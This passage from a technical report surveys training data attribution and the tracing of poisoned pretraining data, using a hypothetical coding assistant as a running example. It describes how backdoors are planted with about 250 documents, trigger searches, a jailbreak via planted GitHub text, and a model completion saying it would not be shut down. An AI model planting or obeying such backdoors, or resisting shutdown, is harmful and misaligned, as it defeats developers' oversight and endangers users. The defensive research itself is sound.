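| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 | 9.9 |

STRIDE took 2.55 hours for the smallest model, then 4.73, 7.27 and 9.93 hours as the models grew. It had the highest LDS at every size, but all the LDS correlations were low. GTE, which uses no information from the model under study, scored higher than LoGra on the largest model and took much less time. STRIDE's scores varied widely between questions, with an average of 0.167 and a standard deviation of 0.131 for the largest model.

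Other evidence for STRIDE is mixed. When Dagli and colleagues trained the models briefly on the highest-ranked examples, the effects were tiny and sometimes went in the wrong direction. They also had OLMo 2 7B complete the sentence "When humans try to shut me down, I will", and it generated a statement that it would not be shut down. The top-ranked training document for this completion was advice for federal contractors during a US government shutdown. The match seems to reflect a shared word rather than explain the answer.

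### What current software can run

*Bergson* can divide a job between several machines. Its developers tested gradient collection on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using 10 million tokens and between 1 and 16 A100 GPUs. They also used it to run MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, on a 7-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned small adapters on 130 million tokens, most of them related to hazardous biology, and scored every token for its effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the most influential 10% of tokens raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing random tokens.

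The methods that are easiest to run at scale tend to be the least accurate. On a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, *Bergson* reports an LDS of 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. The paper recommends choosing the method closest to MAGIC that the budget allows. For a full pretraining corpus, that will often be a method like TrackStar.

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that can handle larger models. It ran three gradient methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four H200 processors with 141 gigabytes of memory each. On average, it was 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library, partly because it chooses how to represent each layer's gradient. It can keep the two lists that LoGra shortens, or multiply them together. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, keeping the lists takes less space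 for texts under 2,048 tokens. The library estimates which form needs less computation for each operation.

Those runs scored only 512 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 260,000 tokens. Ten trillion tokens would be 38 million times as many. The largest published runs therefore look quite different depending on whether one counts parameters or training text:

| Work | Largest model | Training text scored |
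|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | 160 billion tokens, the whole corpus |
| Choe and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 billion tokens |
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion | At least 10 million passages for most behaviours |
| Liu and colleagues (dattri-LLM) | 110 billion | About 260,000 tokens |

Chang and colleagues appear to have run the largest published search of a complete pretraining corpus. Their corpus was 1.6% of the size of the one imagined here.

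None of these papers reports that a developer routinely runs attribution on its pretraining data. Large studies by researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind show that developers can run it, and some may do so without publishing. In *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, a 2024 report on adoption, Cheng, Bae and colleagues still treated efficient and accurate attribution on the most advanced models as a future possibility, and asked how much work it would take. In November 2026, Matlin and colleagues argued that researchers should judge attribution by how much it helps with decisions about pretraining, compared with other methods at the same cost.

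### Working without the weights or the data

An outside auditor may not have the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues studied several versions of this problem, including cases where the auditor knows only the model's general design or can only send it questions. In each case, the auditor trains a proxy model on the same data and calculates attribution scores from the proxy.

The proxy's design mattered more than its size. For the image classifier ResNet-9, a proxy with the same design and size had an LDS of 0.324. A deeper version with more than twice as many parameters scored 0.277, while ResNet-18, which is about as large as that deeper version but structured differently, scored only 0.099. Training a proxy to imitate the target's outputs made little difference. Two models can produce similar outputs and still have very different gradients. Outsiders can often guess a language model's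 general design, since most are transformers, but these experiments used small models and don't show how well a proxy would work for a modern assistant.

All of these approaches assume that the outside auditor has the training data. Without it, the auditor can't score the relevant documents, and can at best use a membership test to check whether the model trained on a particular document. Many companies release a model's weights but not its data or intermediate checkpoints. For these models, methods such as MAGIC and SOURCE work only on fine-tuning that the auditor carries out.

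The auditor can still score a public dataset as a substitute. Choe and colleagues did this with Llama 3, assuming that its 15 trillion training tokens included most of the web text they scored. If the tutorial scores high, training on it would probably encourage the unsafe recommendation, but the score doesn't show that the developer used it.

The developer has both the weights and the data, so it could run the calculation on the auditor's behalf. The auditor would choose the prompts and the documents to score, but would need a way to check that the developer had used the right model and the complete corpus. Cheng and colleagues consider whether AI companies would have reason to offer this kind of access to the public, and whether a government might require it.

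## Linking attribution scores to data sources

Suppose the developer runs attribution for the auditor and returns a list of a thousand high-scoring documents. The auditor has to decide what to do about them, and most of the options apply to a whole source, meaning data with one origin, such as a website, a purchased dataset or the output of one generating model. The company can block a website or drop a supplier. To get from document scores to a finding about a source, the auditor needs the corpus record as well, because the record and the scores answer different questions:

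| | Database provenance | Training data attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Which inputs does this training document depend on, and how? | How would the model's behaviour change without this data? |
| Exactness | Exact, if the developer recorded every operation | An estimate, which usually only retraining can check |
| Unit of data | Whatever the record identifies: a source, a document or a stretch of tokens | Usually one document or training row |
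| What the developer must store | Identifiers and operations | The training text and the model, and for some methods checkpoints or gradient sketches |
| Effect of duplicates | Lists each copy as sufficient | Can give every copy a low score, even if their combined effect is large |
| Cost of a query | A lookup, or the evaluation of one formula | One gradient and a comparison with stored sketches, or a new pass over the corpus |

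### Two copies of the tutorial

Suppose the developer doesn't remove duplicates, so the assistant trains on both the blog's copy of the tutorial, a, and the republished copy, b. Retraining gives these results:

| Copies in the training data | Answers that recommend the flawed release |
|---|---|
| Both | 30% |
| Either one alone | 28% |
| Neither | 10% |

Removing either copy alone lowers the rate by 2 points, and removing both lowers it by 20. An attribution method that correctly estimated the effect of each removal would give each copy a score of 2, and adding the scores would predict a drop of only 4 points from removing both. Shapley values would give each copy 10, which adds up to the correct total but overstates the effect of removing only one.

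If the developer removes duplicates, the model trains on one row, and removing that row lowers the rate by 18 points. Leaving out the licence, the row's provenance polynomial is a + b, which means either a or b alone is enough to produce the row, so blocking only the blog would not change the model.

An auditor can combine the two kinds of evidence by setting a source's symbols to 0, finding the training rows that disappear, and adding up their scores:

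estimated effect of removing a source = sum of the scores of the rows that disappear with it

For example, three rows might have these scores:

| Training row | Provenance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The tutorial | a + b | 0.5 |
| Another post on the blog | a₂ | 0.2 |
| Another page on the second site | b₂ | 0.1 |

Removing the blog deletes only the second row and has an effect of 0.2. Removing the second site has an effect of 0.1, and removing both has an effect of 0.8. If the auditor had instead grouped the scores by the address that deduplication happened to keep, the blog's score would have been 0.7.

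Adding the scores still ignores any overlap between rows. If the copies differ slightly, blocking the blog also brings in the other version's wording, which has no score yet.

### Tracing a complaint back to training data

*Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* (Wu, Flokas and colleagues, 2020) presents Rain, an early system that joined provenance and attribution. Rain is designed for companies that use a model's predictions inside database queries. In the paper's main example, a marketing company uses a model to predict which customers will leave, and a query counts them. The count drops suddenly because a website change corrupted the training data. A client can see that the total is wrong but doesn't know which predictions or training rows caused the error.

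Rain writes the query result as a provenance polynomial whose symbols stand for the model's predictions. Influence functions need something that changes smoothly, so Rain replaces each yes-or-no prediction with its probability and converts the logic as follows:

x and y → x × y

x or y → 1 − (1 − x) × (1 − y)

not x → 1 − x

Suppose three customers have probabilities of leaving of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The ordinary count is 2, and the smooth version, which sums the probabilities, is 1.7. If the client complains that the count should be 3, Rain measures the complaint as (1.7 − 3)² = 1.69. It then uses an influence function to estimate how much removing each training row would reduce this number, and ranks the rows by that estimate. The top rows are those whose removal would raise the count. Nobody has to identify which customer the model got wrong to produce this ranking.

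The conversion assumes that the parts of an expression are independent, which is false when the same prediction appears twice. For example, if x has a probability of 0.5, the conversion gives "x and x" a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

Wu and colleagues also tried first choosing which predictions to correct and then looking for the training rows behind them. This two-stage method often chose the wrong predictions, because many different corrections produce the same total. In one test, a model matched publication records from two databases, and the researchers mislabelled half of the true matches in its training data. On a scale where 1 means all the mislabelled rows came first, Rain's main method scored 0.99, the two-stage method scored 0.71, and ranking rows by their training loss scored 0.35. Rain did much worse on two tests with spam emails, scoring 0.12 and 0.40, but the other methods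 scored even lower.

Complaints about totals can also save a lot of work. When the researchers labelled some images of the digit 1 as 7, one complaint about the number of 1s was enough to find nearly all the bad labels. Correcting more than 200 individual predictions instead gave a score of about 0.87. The client doesn't need to give the exact total, but must be right about whether it should be higher or lower, or Rain will look for the wrong rows.

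Duplicates were also a problem in a test on income data, where only 118 of the 6,512 training rows were unique. Rain removes ten rows at a time, retrains and ranks the rest again, so it can work through a group of copies. Even so, the two-stage method and the loss ranking found none of the mislabelled rows. Rain's main method did best when it was given two complaints, one about men and one about people in their forties, because the mislabelled rows all belonged to men in that age group.

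Most of these tests used linear models, which take seconds to retrain. The same approach would suit an auditor who has only a summary of the coding assistant's behaviour, such as a chart of unsafe recommendations per week. The auditor could explain the smooth version of the weekly total, but couldn't retrain the assistant after every ten rows.

### Dividing credit between suppliers

Rain uses provenance for what happens after the model makes its predictions, while Datascope uses it for the steps before training. In *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines*, Karlaš, Dao and colleagues (2022) aimed to compute Shapley values for the original records instead of the processed rows that the model trains on.

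Calculating these exactly normally requires training a model on every possible subset of the records. Datascope instead replaces the model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new case the same label as the most similar training rows. If the two copies of the tutorial are the closest rows to a user's question, the classifier predicts "flawed release" whenever a or b is present. The expression a + b then describes both the data and the prediction, and Datascope can count the subsets that lead to each prediction without training any models.

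Datascope's running time grows only slightly faster than the number of records when it uses one nearest neighbour and simple pipelines. Sampling methods that retrain the real model could take an hour on 1,000 examples. Datascope was 100 to 1,000 times faster than these methods for logistic regression and up to 10,000 times faster for a slower model, and it was usually about as good at finding wrong labels. It handled up to a million training rows in minutes.

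To score suppliers, Datascope gives all of a supplier's rows the same symbol, so they enter or leave the data together. Karlaš and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated suppliers, whose labels ranged from all correct to all wrong. Datascope ranked the suppliers, and the researchers then corrected one supplier's labels at a time.

Datascope's speed depends on assumptions that a web corpus breaks. The pipelines it handles efficiently don't merge duplicates, so their polynomials contain no plus signs. If a step depends on the whole dataset, such as scaling a column by its average, Datascope calculates the average once and reuses it for every subset. This approximation probably works for an average, but it's less convincing for a deduplication rule, where removing one page can bring back another. Replacing a language model with a nearest-neighbour classifier is also a big change. The resulting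 values may help find bad labels or divide payments between suppliers, but they don't estimate what the assistant would do without a given supplier's data.

### Recording gradients and sources together

*Traceprop* describes software that works with the actual model. Most attribution software makes an extra pass over the training data after training to recalculate gradients that were discarded during training. Traceprop shrinks each example's gradient to a sketch during training and stores it with a record of the file and rows the example came from. It also collects the information needed for a curvature correction.

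The tests fine-tuned small adapters on language models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Traceprop added 2.6% to training time for the smaller model and 11.3% for the larger one. LogIX, the software that implements LoGra, added 10.7% and 27.0% in its fastest configuration. The two models used different number formats, so these figures don't show how the overhead grows with model size. Traceprop and LogIX were about equally accurate on a tiny model, small enough for the author to retrain many times, with linear datamodeling scores of 0.641 and 0.639.

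Traceprop can also rank sources. For one prediction, a source's score is

(size of the prediction's gradient on the source's columns) × (total influence of the source's rows ÷ the source's share of all rows)

The total covers only the most influential rows. Dividing by the source's share stops a large source from ranking first just because it has more rows. The table shows how often the top-ranked source was correct on four tabular datasets. The baseline uses only the first factor and ignores the training rows.

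| Dataset | Traceprop | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (criminal reoffending) | 0.630 | 0.466 |
| Home Credit (loan applications) | 0.567 | 0.524 |
| Lending Club (loans) | 0.670 | 0.619 |
| Bank Marketing (phone sales) | 0.481 | 0.503 |

Influence scores helped on three of the four datasets, but on two of those they added only 4 or 5 points. They didn't help on the fourth, possibly because it was a single survey table that the author had split into artificial sources.

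The formula also doesn't transfer easily to a language model. Each source in a loan dataset can supply its own columns, such as income or credit history, but a language model processes text from every website with the same parameters, so there are no separate columns to measure. The total also ignores the direction of each influence, so a website that discouraged the flawed release could score as high as one that encouraged it. An auditor would need to keep the sign of each influence to tell them apart.

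*Traceprop* also reports two null results. On a model with 160 million parameters, fine-tuned to classify film reviews, every attribution method had an LDS of about 0.07 or less, too low to tell the methods apart. The model could probably do most of the task already, so no single example mattered much. In a search for wrong labels, ranking examples by attribution score worked exactly as well as ranking them by gradient size, because the two rankings were mathematically the same. Adding a curvature correction made the results slightly worse. An auditor who links such scores to a perfect record of sources will still have weak evidence about those sources.

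### Training a model to name its sources

A developer could also try to train the model itself to name the dataset behind an answer, as Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *DEBUGLM*. Each training example appears once as an ordinary question and answer, and once with a special marker before the question and a tag for the example's dataset after the answer. After training, a developer who adds the marker to a question gets an answer followed by a tag, while ordinary users see only the answer.

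The researchers used five datasets, covering fictional authors, medical advice, common misconceptions, harmful requests and hazardous science. On new questions from these datasets, a version of Llama-3-8B identified the correct dataset 95.9% of the time. A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters scored 98.0%, although it used only the text of the answer, with no information from inside the model. With Qwen-3-8B, the figures were 95.7% and 98.6%.

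These results show that the tags are usually correct in the sense that the question came from the named dataset. They don't show that the dataset caused the answer. Training rewards the model for predicting the tag from the question and answer, so a perfectly trained model would choose tags according to

probability of a tag ∝ (the dataset's share of the examples) × (how likely such a question and answer are in that dataset)

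This expression does not depend on what the model would have answered without the dataset. Suppose the coding assistant learned to recommend the flawed release in pretraining, and the company then fine-tuned it on a supplier's coding answers, none of which mention that release. A user's question about fetching a web page resembles the supplier's data, so the assistant would probably name the supplier as the source of its answer.

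Something similar seems to have happened in the experiments. Qwen-3-8B answered 77.1% of the hazardous science questions correctly before any of this training and 78.2% afterwards, so the dataset made little difference to its accuracy. Yet after training, the model named the hazardous science dataset in its tag every time.

Mo and colleagues argue that the model has learned more than surface style, and they give three further tests:

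- **Short answers.** When the models had to reply with a single letter, they still named the right dataset, while methods that compared the reply with training text failed. But the models could also read the question, and the other methods saw only the letter.
- **Reworded questions.** The models were right every time on new questions about the fictional authors. All these questions had the same correct tag, so recognising the topic was enough.
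- **Two sources.** Llama-3-8B found both sources of a combined answer 99.6% of the time, compared with 95.8% for the classifier. A success meant that both correct tags appeared somewhere in ten attempts, and extra wrong tags didn't count against it.

A causal test would be to remove one dataset, retrain the model, and check whether the answers tagged with that dataset changed more than the others. Mo and colleagues don't report such a test.

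After fine-tuning with this method, Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 58.6% to 52.1%, and Qwen's fell from 70.1% to 68.7%. Some of the drop may be due to the fine-tuning itself rather than the tags, because the comparison was with the original models. A developer can't add tags to a model that has already finished training, and Mo and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately train a model to produce false tags. A tag is therefore best used as a quick suggestion of where to look, and a separate classifier may work just as well for that.

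### Matching text

OLMoTrace finds word-for-word matches between an answer and the training data, but doesn't estimate influence. Liu and colleagues made it fast by sorting every position in the corpus by the text that follows it. To find the longest match starting at a given word of the answer, the program locates where the text from that word onward would fall in this order. The longest match is always at one of the two neighbouring entries, and finding them takes about 40 steps in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

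The program then keeps the matches made up of the rarest words, about 23 for an answer of 450 tokens. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them with BM25. Its index covers pretraining, midtraining and post-training data, so a match can also show the training stage at which the model saw a phrase. A language model judge rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant to the answer.

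Two of the tool's rules would be a problem for the coding assistant. A match can't continue past a full stop, so the tool would probably break up a version number such as 2.31.0. And if a phrase appears in more than ten documents, the tool shows ten at random, so if 10,000 pages contain the phrase, the tutorial has a 0.1% chance of appearing. An auditor would do better to search the underlying index directly for the full installation command and count the results by website.

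Renamed identifiers in code mainly affect longer matches. In tests reported in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, OLMoTrace did better than another method on snippets of 7 tokens, but its ranking score was 30 to 45 points lower on snippets longer than 15 tokens.

#### A test with invented articles

When thousands of pages state a fact, it's hard to test whether a search has found its true source. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (*DataDignity*, 2026) avoided this problem with FakeWiki, a set of 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist. They trained nine models on the articles, asked five questions about each article, and tested whether a method could find the right article from the model's answer.

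They also wrote "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject, style and much of its wording but remove or change the facts that answer the questions. A search that only looks for similar text will rank these highly. They disguised some questions, for instance by setting them in a role-play. The table shows how often the right article was among the first ten results, averaged over the nine models.

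| Question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| In a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| With many words replaced | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

ScoringModel is a small network trained to match answers with articles, with anti-documents included as wrong choices. SteerFuse, which needs no such training, combines a text search with a measure of whether reading an article pushes the model's activations towards the answer. On average, the combination was only 2 points better than the stronger of its two parts, so the activations added little.

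Even the best method missed the right article almost half the time, in a collection far smaller than a web corpus. ScoringModel was also trained on thousands of answers with known sources, which an auditor rarely has. Li and colleagues compared ScoringModel only with text searches, so the results don't show whether gradient methods would do better.

FakeWiki tests whether a document supports an answer, and it counts a paraphrase of the right article as correct. This resembles the provenance view of copies, in which either copy is sufficient. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank doesn't prove that a document caused an answer. To test for causation, they would have to retrain a model without the article and all its paraphrases.

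### Sources or documents

Scoring a whole source works best when many of its documents push the model in the same direction. Suppose a website has 100 pages that each raise the contrast between the flawed and the safe release by 0.01. If the typical error in each page's score is 0.05, no single page stands out. But the true effects add up to 1, while the typical error in the total is only 0.05 × √100 = 0.5 if the errors are independent. Errors that all the pages share, such as a high score for a common format, don't cancel.

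Source scores also suit decisions about suppliers, because the company would drop all of a supplier's 50,000 coding answers or none of them. Copies of a document also belong in one group, even if they came from different websites.

Document scores work better when only a few pages cause the behaviour. If someone planted five pages on a website with 100,000 harmless ones, each planted page might score 0.1 with a typical error of 0.01, so it would be easy to detect. The total for the website would be 0.5 with a typical error of 0.01 × √100,000, or about 3.2, which would hide the effect of the planted pages. Document scores are also necessary when the company wants to keep most of a source and remove only the harmful part.

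An auditor who doesn't know which situation applies should calculate both document scores and source totals, since the totals take little extra computation once the documents have scores. It helps to report each source's average per token alongside its total, because a very large website can have a high total without being unusual. The auditor should also choose how to group the documents before seeing any scores, because grouping the same pages by website, by crawl or by supplier can change which source ranks first.

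## Finding poisoned training data

If someone planted the tutorial on purpose, it will be harder to find. An attacker can choose text that passes the developer's filters, and the planted text can be a tiny share of the corpus. The attacker may also be trying to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, and ordinary testing will probably miss it.

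### How little poison is enough

The main evidence on how much poisoned data an attack needs comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data to make the models write gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase.

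Poisoning worked on models of every size with 250 documents, but on none of them with 100. The largest model was still vulnerable despite training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be a huge amount of text for a large model.

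In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though. Anthropic, which took part in the study, notes that earlier research found that making models write flawed code or ignore their safety rules was harder. It also says the pattern may not hold for larger models. The study didn't test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor.

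The figure of 250 may not apply to the coding assistant either. An attacker might need many more planted pages, because the assistant's unsafe recommendation needs no special trigger and the planted pages would have to compete with many ordinary pages that recommend other releases.

Anthropic also points out that developers have one advantage, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. This only helps if the developer has kept the data.

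### The order of an investigation

Before anything else, the company should save a copy of the model, the training data and the logs, preferably in tamper-proof storage. The investigation could then go as follows:

1. Confirm the behaviour. Run a fixed set of prompts many times, without the company's usual instructions and reference documents. Change one part of a prompt at a time to find out what sets the behaviour off, and run the same prompts on saved checkpoints to see when it began.
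2. Rank suspect documents, using both text search and attribution.
3. Look up each suspect's source and date in the lineage record, along with who added it to the corpus.
4. Quarantine related data. This includes copies, other documents from the same contributor or period, and anything that another model wrote from them. Keep this data as evidence, but don't train on it.
5. Retrain the model without the quarantined data, or try to repair it.
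6. Test again, with the original prompts and new ones.

A backdoor may not show up in a model's checkpoints until well after the first poisoned documents enter training. In the October 2025 study, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models showed no sign of the backdoor until they had trained on at least 100 poisoned documents. An auditor who searched only the data between the last normal checkpoint and the first abnormal one would miss all of those. It is safer to treat the first abnormal checkpoint as the latest point at which the attack could have started, and to search all the data before it.

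### Why a smaller search helps

Suppose a corpus of ten billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and the auditor's detector wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents. Suppose also that the lineage record narrows the search to one million documents.

| Documents searched | Clean documents flagged | Poisoned documents flagged | Share of flagged documents that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten billion | 10,000,000 | 250 | 0.0025% |
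| One million | 1,000 | 250 | 20% |

At one minute each, reading the flagged documents would take about 167,000 hours in the first case and 21 hours in the second. The detector is the same in both cases, but lineage shortens the search by removing clean documents from it.

This calculation assumes that all 250 poisoned documents are among the million and that the detector catches every one. If only half of them are, and the detector catches 90% of those, about 112 of the 1,112 flagged documents are poisoned, or 10%.

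The calculation also assumes that the false alarm rate stays the same, which is optimistic because a narrower search usually leaves documents on the same subject as the poison, and these are harder to tell apart from it. If the rate rises to 1%, the auditor gets 10,000 false alarms and only 2.4% of the flagged documents are poisoned. That share is still about a thousand times higher than in a search of the whole corpus. But if the attacker spread the text over unrelated websites and many months, the record may not narrow the search at all.

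#### Filtering before training

A similar calculation shows why developers can't rely on filters alone. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. They assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, about 287,000 tokens in all, are enough to create a backdoor. An attacker would have to supply 1,000 times as much to get that amount past the filter, or 287 million tokens, which is only 0.00029% of the corpus. If the filter removed 99% of poisoned text, 29 million tokens would be enough.

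Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, which raises the first result to 420 million tokens, or 0.00042% of the corpus, but doesn't change the conclusion. The size of the imaginary model creates a bigger uncertainty, because it has 5 trillion parameters, nearly 400 times as many as the largest model in the study. The calculation also treats each document as a separate chance to get past the filter, whereas a real filter might catch all of a batch of similar documents or none of them.

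The filter helps the investigator even when it fails to stop the attack, because an attacker who has to supply 250,000 documents instead of 250 leaves many more traces. These include the rejected documents, if the developer keeps a record of them.

### Dates as evidence

An attacker can invent an author or a website, but can't put a page into last year's crawl. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, use this to describe attacks by their timing instead of their size. They define two measures:

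earliness = end of data collection − date of the first poisoned example + 1

duration = date of the last poisoned example − date of the first + 1

If collection ended in December and the suspect pages date from July to September, the attack has an earliness of 12 − 7 + 1 = 6 months and a duration of 9 − 7 + 1 = 3 months.

They also propose a defence for systems that developers retrain regularly. Suppose a company trains five models, each on two consecutive months of data and each starting one month later than the last, and uses their majority vote. An attack that lasts one month can reach at most two of the models, and if the other three agree, they outvote those two. The defence doesn't suit a language model that trains once on all the data, but the dates are still useful for an investigation.

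Defences that use dates rely on the assumption that attackers can't set those dates directly. That assumption is reasonable for the dataset Wang and Feizi used, about 192,000 headlines from the news site HuffPost, because contributors can't choose the publication date. But on most websites, the owner can put any date on a page. The date when a crawler first collected the text is better evidence, and comparing hashes of the page from each crawl shows when an old page changed.

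Deduplication can hide that date if it keeps the newest copy, as it did for near-copies in Olmo 3, so the record also needs the dates of the discarded copies.

For the coding assistant, the auditor could plot when pages recommending the flawed release first appeared. Most should date from around the time of that release. A burst of such pages two years later, on sites that all launched in the same month, would be worth investigating. It wouldn't prove an attack, because a popular course with outdated instructions could cause a similar burst.

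Dates could also help narrow a search to a million documents. If the corpus came from 104 equally large crawls, the number Olmo 3 used, searching only three of them would leave about 290 million of the ten billion documents. If one in 300 of those mentions the package, searching only the ones that do would leave just under a million.

### Tests of tracing methods

In several studies, researchers planted bad data in a fine-tuning set and tested whether a method could find it. Poison Forensics, an early method from 2022, groups training examples by their estimated influence on the model, then repeatedly discards groups that seem unrelated to the bad behaviour. When Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested it on code-completion models in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, it missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files. They explain that poisoned code closely resembles normal code, so it doesn't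 form its own group.

#### Representation gradient tracing

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepT, a method that uses a model's activations instead of its parameters. RepT describes each example with two lists of numbers from one layer. The first is the layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. The second shows how the activations at the start of the answer would have to change to make that answer more likely. RepT then ranks training examples by how closely their lists match those of a bad answer.

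In the backdoor test, 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned. On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, more than 99% of RepT's 250 highest-ranked examples were poisoned. Most methods based on parameter gradients did little better than chance (5%), and the best of them reached 24% in its top ten.

The main comparison does not include text search, which is an important omission. The poisoned examples and the prompts that set off the backdoor all contained the same trigger. Searching the training data for unusual words from those prompts might have found the poisoned examples with far less computation.

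The high share of poisoned examples also makes the task easier. On average, fewer than one of the 4,750 clean examples reached RepT's top 250, a false alarm rate of roughly 0.01%. At the same rate, about a million clean documents in a corpus of ten billion would score as high as the poisoned ones.

#### Tracing unsafe code

Gao and colleagues poisoned a more realistic share of the training data, usually 20 files alongside 80,000 clean ones, or 0.025%. In one test, which is close to the coding assistant's case, the poisoned model wrote code that used the `requests` package with a security check turned off.

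The CodeTracer method starts from one bad completion. A language model writes a structured description of what is unsafe about it. An encoder then finds the 500 training files with the most similar code, and the language model compares each file with the description to decide whether the file does the same unsafe thing.

Across eight kinds of attack and three kinds of unsafe code, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. It also flagged 25 to 72 clean files each time, so when there were 20 poisoned files, more than half of the flagged files were clean. The flagged files were few enough for a person to check. Each investigation took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

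Simpler methods did much worse on the one kind of unsafe code where the researchers compared them. Choosing the 500 files by text similarity missed 40% to 95% of the poison. CodeQL, a program that scans code for known flaws, missed 47% to 100%.

CodeTracer also worked on a corpus with 8 million clean files, where it missed at most 2% of the poisoned ones. The language model examines at most 500 files, whatever the size of the corpus, so CodeTracer can't flag more than that. In a larger corpus, ordinary files with similar code could push poisoned files out of the top 500.

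CodeTracer finds files that contain the same unsafe code but doesn't measure their influence, and an innocent programmer may have written some of them. Gao and colleagues also warn that someone could submit a fake report of a bad completion, for instance to get a competitor's files removed. This is another reason for auditors to reproduce the behaviour themselves before they start.

#### Following the gradient

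Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, studied emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that a model can learn from insecure code. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by comparing their gradients with gradients from the model's harmful answers. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one scored higher 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5% for a Mistral model, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

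These results are impressive because the code and the harmful answers have almost nothing in common on the surface, but they are too weak for finding a few documents in a large corpus. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a cutoff that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents would catch about 16 of 250 poisoned documents at the Mistral model's accuracy, and about one at the Qwen model's.

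The method is more useful as a filter. Reddy and colleagues calculated gradients for only the last few layers of a small model, which let them make sketches for all 939,343 examples in a public fine-tuning dataset in about an hour on eight processors. They then removed the 20% that best matched a collection of unsafe answers. A standard attack on safety training succeeded 37% of the time on a Qwen model trained on the remaining examples, compared with 47.7% when it was trained on the full dataset and 47.3% when another language model chose which examples to remove. Nobody had planted harmful data in this dataset, so the test doesn't measure how well the filter finds poison. A list of 188,000 examples also wouldn't be enough evidence for an auditor to accuse anyone.

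#### Poison rates compared

| Test | Bad examples in the data | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *Follow the Gradient*, insecure code | 6,000 of 12,000 | 50% |
| RepT, backdoor | 250 of 5,000 | 5% |
| CodeTracer, most attacks | 20 beside 80,000 | 0.025% |
| CodeTracer, largest test | Usually 20 beside 8 million | 0.00025% |
| 250 documents in a pretraining corpus | 250 of ten billion | 0.0000025% |

A 5% poisoning rate is two million times the rate in the last row. None of these studies tested tracing at that lowest rate or on pretraining data. Until someone does, it makes sense to narrow the search with lineage first, then use methods like these on the remaining data.

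### When nothing has gone wrong yet

All of these methods start from a bad answer, but a backdoor may not have produced one yet. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) created about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to test whether a defender could find the trigger before that happens. The defender could examine the model's parameters and knew what kind of behaviour to worry about, but had no training data.

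The simplest method was the most successful. It added each of about 24,000 tokens to test prompts separately and ranked the tokens by how often they caused the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, and although an auditor can try every token in a model's vocabulary, they can't try every possible phrase. Three methods that used gradients to search for triggers never found the planted one.

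There were also false alarms. On one model, 97% of random tokens caused the behaviour, so the trigger's top ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating a model as suspicious if random tokens set off the behaviour this easily. Some of their backdoors had no fixed trigger words and made the model hostile whenever the conversation was about a particular person.

An auditor who has the training data could draw up a better list of candidates, such as unusual phrases that recur in documents from one contributor. *ToxScreen* doesn't show how much this would help, because its defender had no data to search.

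### When a trusted source is compromised

Sources with a good reputation also need auditing, because attackers can get text into them. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens that a developer collects from Wikipedia. This would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining corpus, and far more than 250 documents.

Banerjee and Aarne describe a case from 2025 in which a security researcher placed text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the text, and users could then get around the model's safety rules. A record that listed only "GitHub" as the source would be of little use, because a company that makes a coding assistant is unlikely to stop using GitHub.

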